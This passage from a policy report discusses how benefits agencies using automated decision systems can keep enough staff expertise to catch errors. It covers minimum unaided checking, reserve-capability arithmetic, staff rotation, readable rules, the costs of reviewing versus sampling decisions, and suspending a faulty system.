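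Hours are a crude measure, though, because an officer could fill them with easy claims and never learn whether she decided them correctly. Gan and Gan suggest adapting all three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors the agency needs its staff to catch. They have not tried this proposal in an agency.

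The agency also has to record unaided casework. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because using automation did not maintain their skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. A benefits agency that encourages unaided casework without recording it will probably get less of it whenever the backlog grows.

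In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring an organisation to be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep enough expertise anyway. With the best checker, the requirement adds about 15%. A minimum standard also means that an agency doesn't need to estimate how often its system will fail, which few agencies have enough experience to do.

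### How large a reserve to hold

An agency that skips these measures and waits until the system fails to retrain its staff may be too late. Gan and Gan show why with simple arithmetic. Suppose the agency needs a capability of 1, in any unit, and loses 10% of its capability each period. New training starts when the system fails and takes four periods to add any capability. The agency then has to get through the current period and the next three with the capability it already has.

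If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To still have 1 in the fourth period, it must start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3}=1.372$$

More generally, the starting amount is the required capability divided by q^(L − 1), where q is the share of capability that remains after each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

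If the agency has to catch 90% of errors without the checker, its staff need a capability of 8.31, as in the previous example. Staff who start at that level catch 90% in the first period and about 81% in the fourth. To stay at 90% throughout, they have to start at 11.4, a level at which they catch about 96%.

The size of the reserve depends heavily on the loss rate. If departures raise the loss rate from 10% to 20% per period, the starting amount rises from 1.372 to 1.953. Trainees who are close to finishing reduce the amount needed, as does the practice staff get from working manually during the failure. An agency also needs less if it accepts more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lowers the requirement for the 90% target from 8.31 to 4.26.

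The 10% and the four periods are made-up figures. A real agency would have to estimate its loss rate from repeated tests and could base the delay on how long its trainees take to become competent. The reserve also does not protect against an error that nobody has noticed, like the cleaner's.

### Rotating staff between casework and design

Someone with recent experience of claims has to tell the developers about late wages. An agency could second housing officers for, say, six months to the team that writes and tests the system, and have the designers spend a few weeks deciding claims. The officers would return knowing what the system leaves out.

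De Bruijn and colleagues also suggest that experts who help to develop an algorithm write a leaflet like the one that comes with a medicine, listing the algorithm's risks and how not to use it. A one-line warning that the model does not account for wages paid late would let a new officer catch an error that they would otherwise need ten years' experience to suspect.

Rotation takes experienced people away from claims when the agency may already be short of them. Officers who enjoy the design work may not come back, and their knowledge of claims then becomes dated. Gan and Gan mention rotation as an established response to the risks of automation but consider it useful only if it preserves the ability the agency needs. An agency could check this by testing officers on the same planted errors before and after a secondment.

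### Using readable rules

Where the law sets definite criteria, an agency can write them as rules that officers can read, each with a reference to the section of the statute it applies. De Bruijn and colleagues think that rule-based systems are sufficient for simple decisions with little impact, but such systems also suit some decisions with more impact. When an officer and the program reach different results on a claim, she can go through the rules to find the step that caused the difference. With the cleaner's claim, she would find a rule that counts the March payment as March income and know at once what was missing.

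The agency has to keep the rules readable by having an officer approve every change and by removing old exceptions instead of adding new ones. Otherwise its rules will become "virtually untraceable", as they did at the Dutch agencies. Readability does not ensure that anyone reads the rules. Australia's income averaging, for example, was simple enough for anyone to follow. The method does not suit decisions where the law requires judgment, such as whether an asylum seeker is credible, because a rule would settle in advance what the law leaves to the individual case.

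### When reviewing every case is not worth the cost

When errors are rare, reviewing every decision takes a lot of expert time for each error found. If the system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and experts spend 20 minutes on each decision and catch 75% of the errors, they spend about 444 hours for each error they catch. That much time might be justified for decisions to take a child from her parents, but not for catching a small fine sent to the wrong address.

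Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a system gets one in 1,000 decisions wrong, and expert reviewers catch 75% of the errors but also flag 5% of the sound decisions. In 100,000 decisions, they correctly flag 75 errors and wrongly flag 4,995 sound decisions. If they can reverse a decision without a second opinion, the review creates far more errors than it removes. With the same reviewers, it reduces the number of errors only if the system gets more than 6.25% of decisions wrong. An office can reduce wrongful reversals by having a second person check flagged decisions. It could also confine the review to refusals, because overturning a sound refusal usually does less harm than leaving a wrong one in place.

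Sampling takes much less time. If a fault affects 1% of claims and reviewers recognise it three times out of four, reviewing a random sample of about 400 claims takes 133 hours and has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. One example is enough to start a search for similar claims, but only if somebody treats it as a possible pattern instead of just correcting the file. Until that search is done, affected people outside the sample are left with wrong decisions.

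Deferral means that the system decides the clear cases and passes the rest to people, as the Dutch housing benefit algorithm does. An office could defer every refusal, or only claims with warning signs, such as a month's pay more than double the claimant's average, which would have caught the cleaner's claim. Someone who knows claims has to choose the signs, because a system that doesn't account for late wages will assign her claim the same confidence as any other. The office can also delay decisions while a checker is unavailable, provided that claimants can manage without the money or the office pays them provisionally.

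Suspending the system is the last resort, and from December 2027 the AI Act will sometimes require it. The office then has to decide claims by hand or leave people waiting. Deciding 24,000 claims a year by hand would raise its workload from 2,000 hours to 8,000. Gan and Gan's reserve concerns how well staff can find errors, not how many claims they can process, so an agency needs a separate plan for the extra hours, such as borrowing officers from other offices or paying the most urgent claims first and checking them later. An agency that lacks both the skill and the staff to work without its system will find it very hard to switch off, even when it knows the system is wrong.
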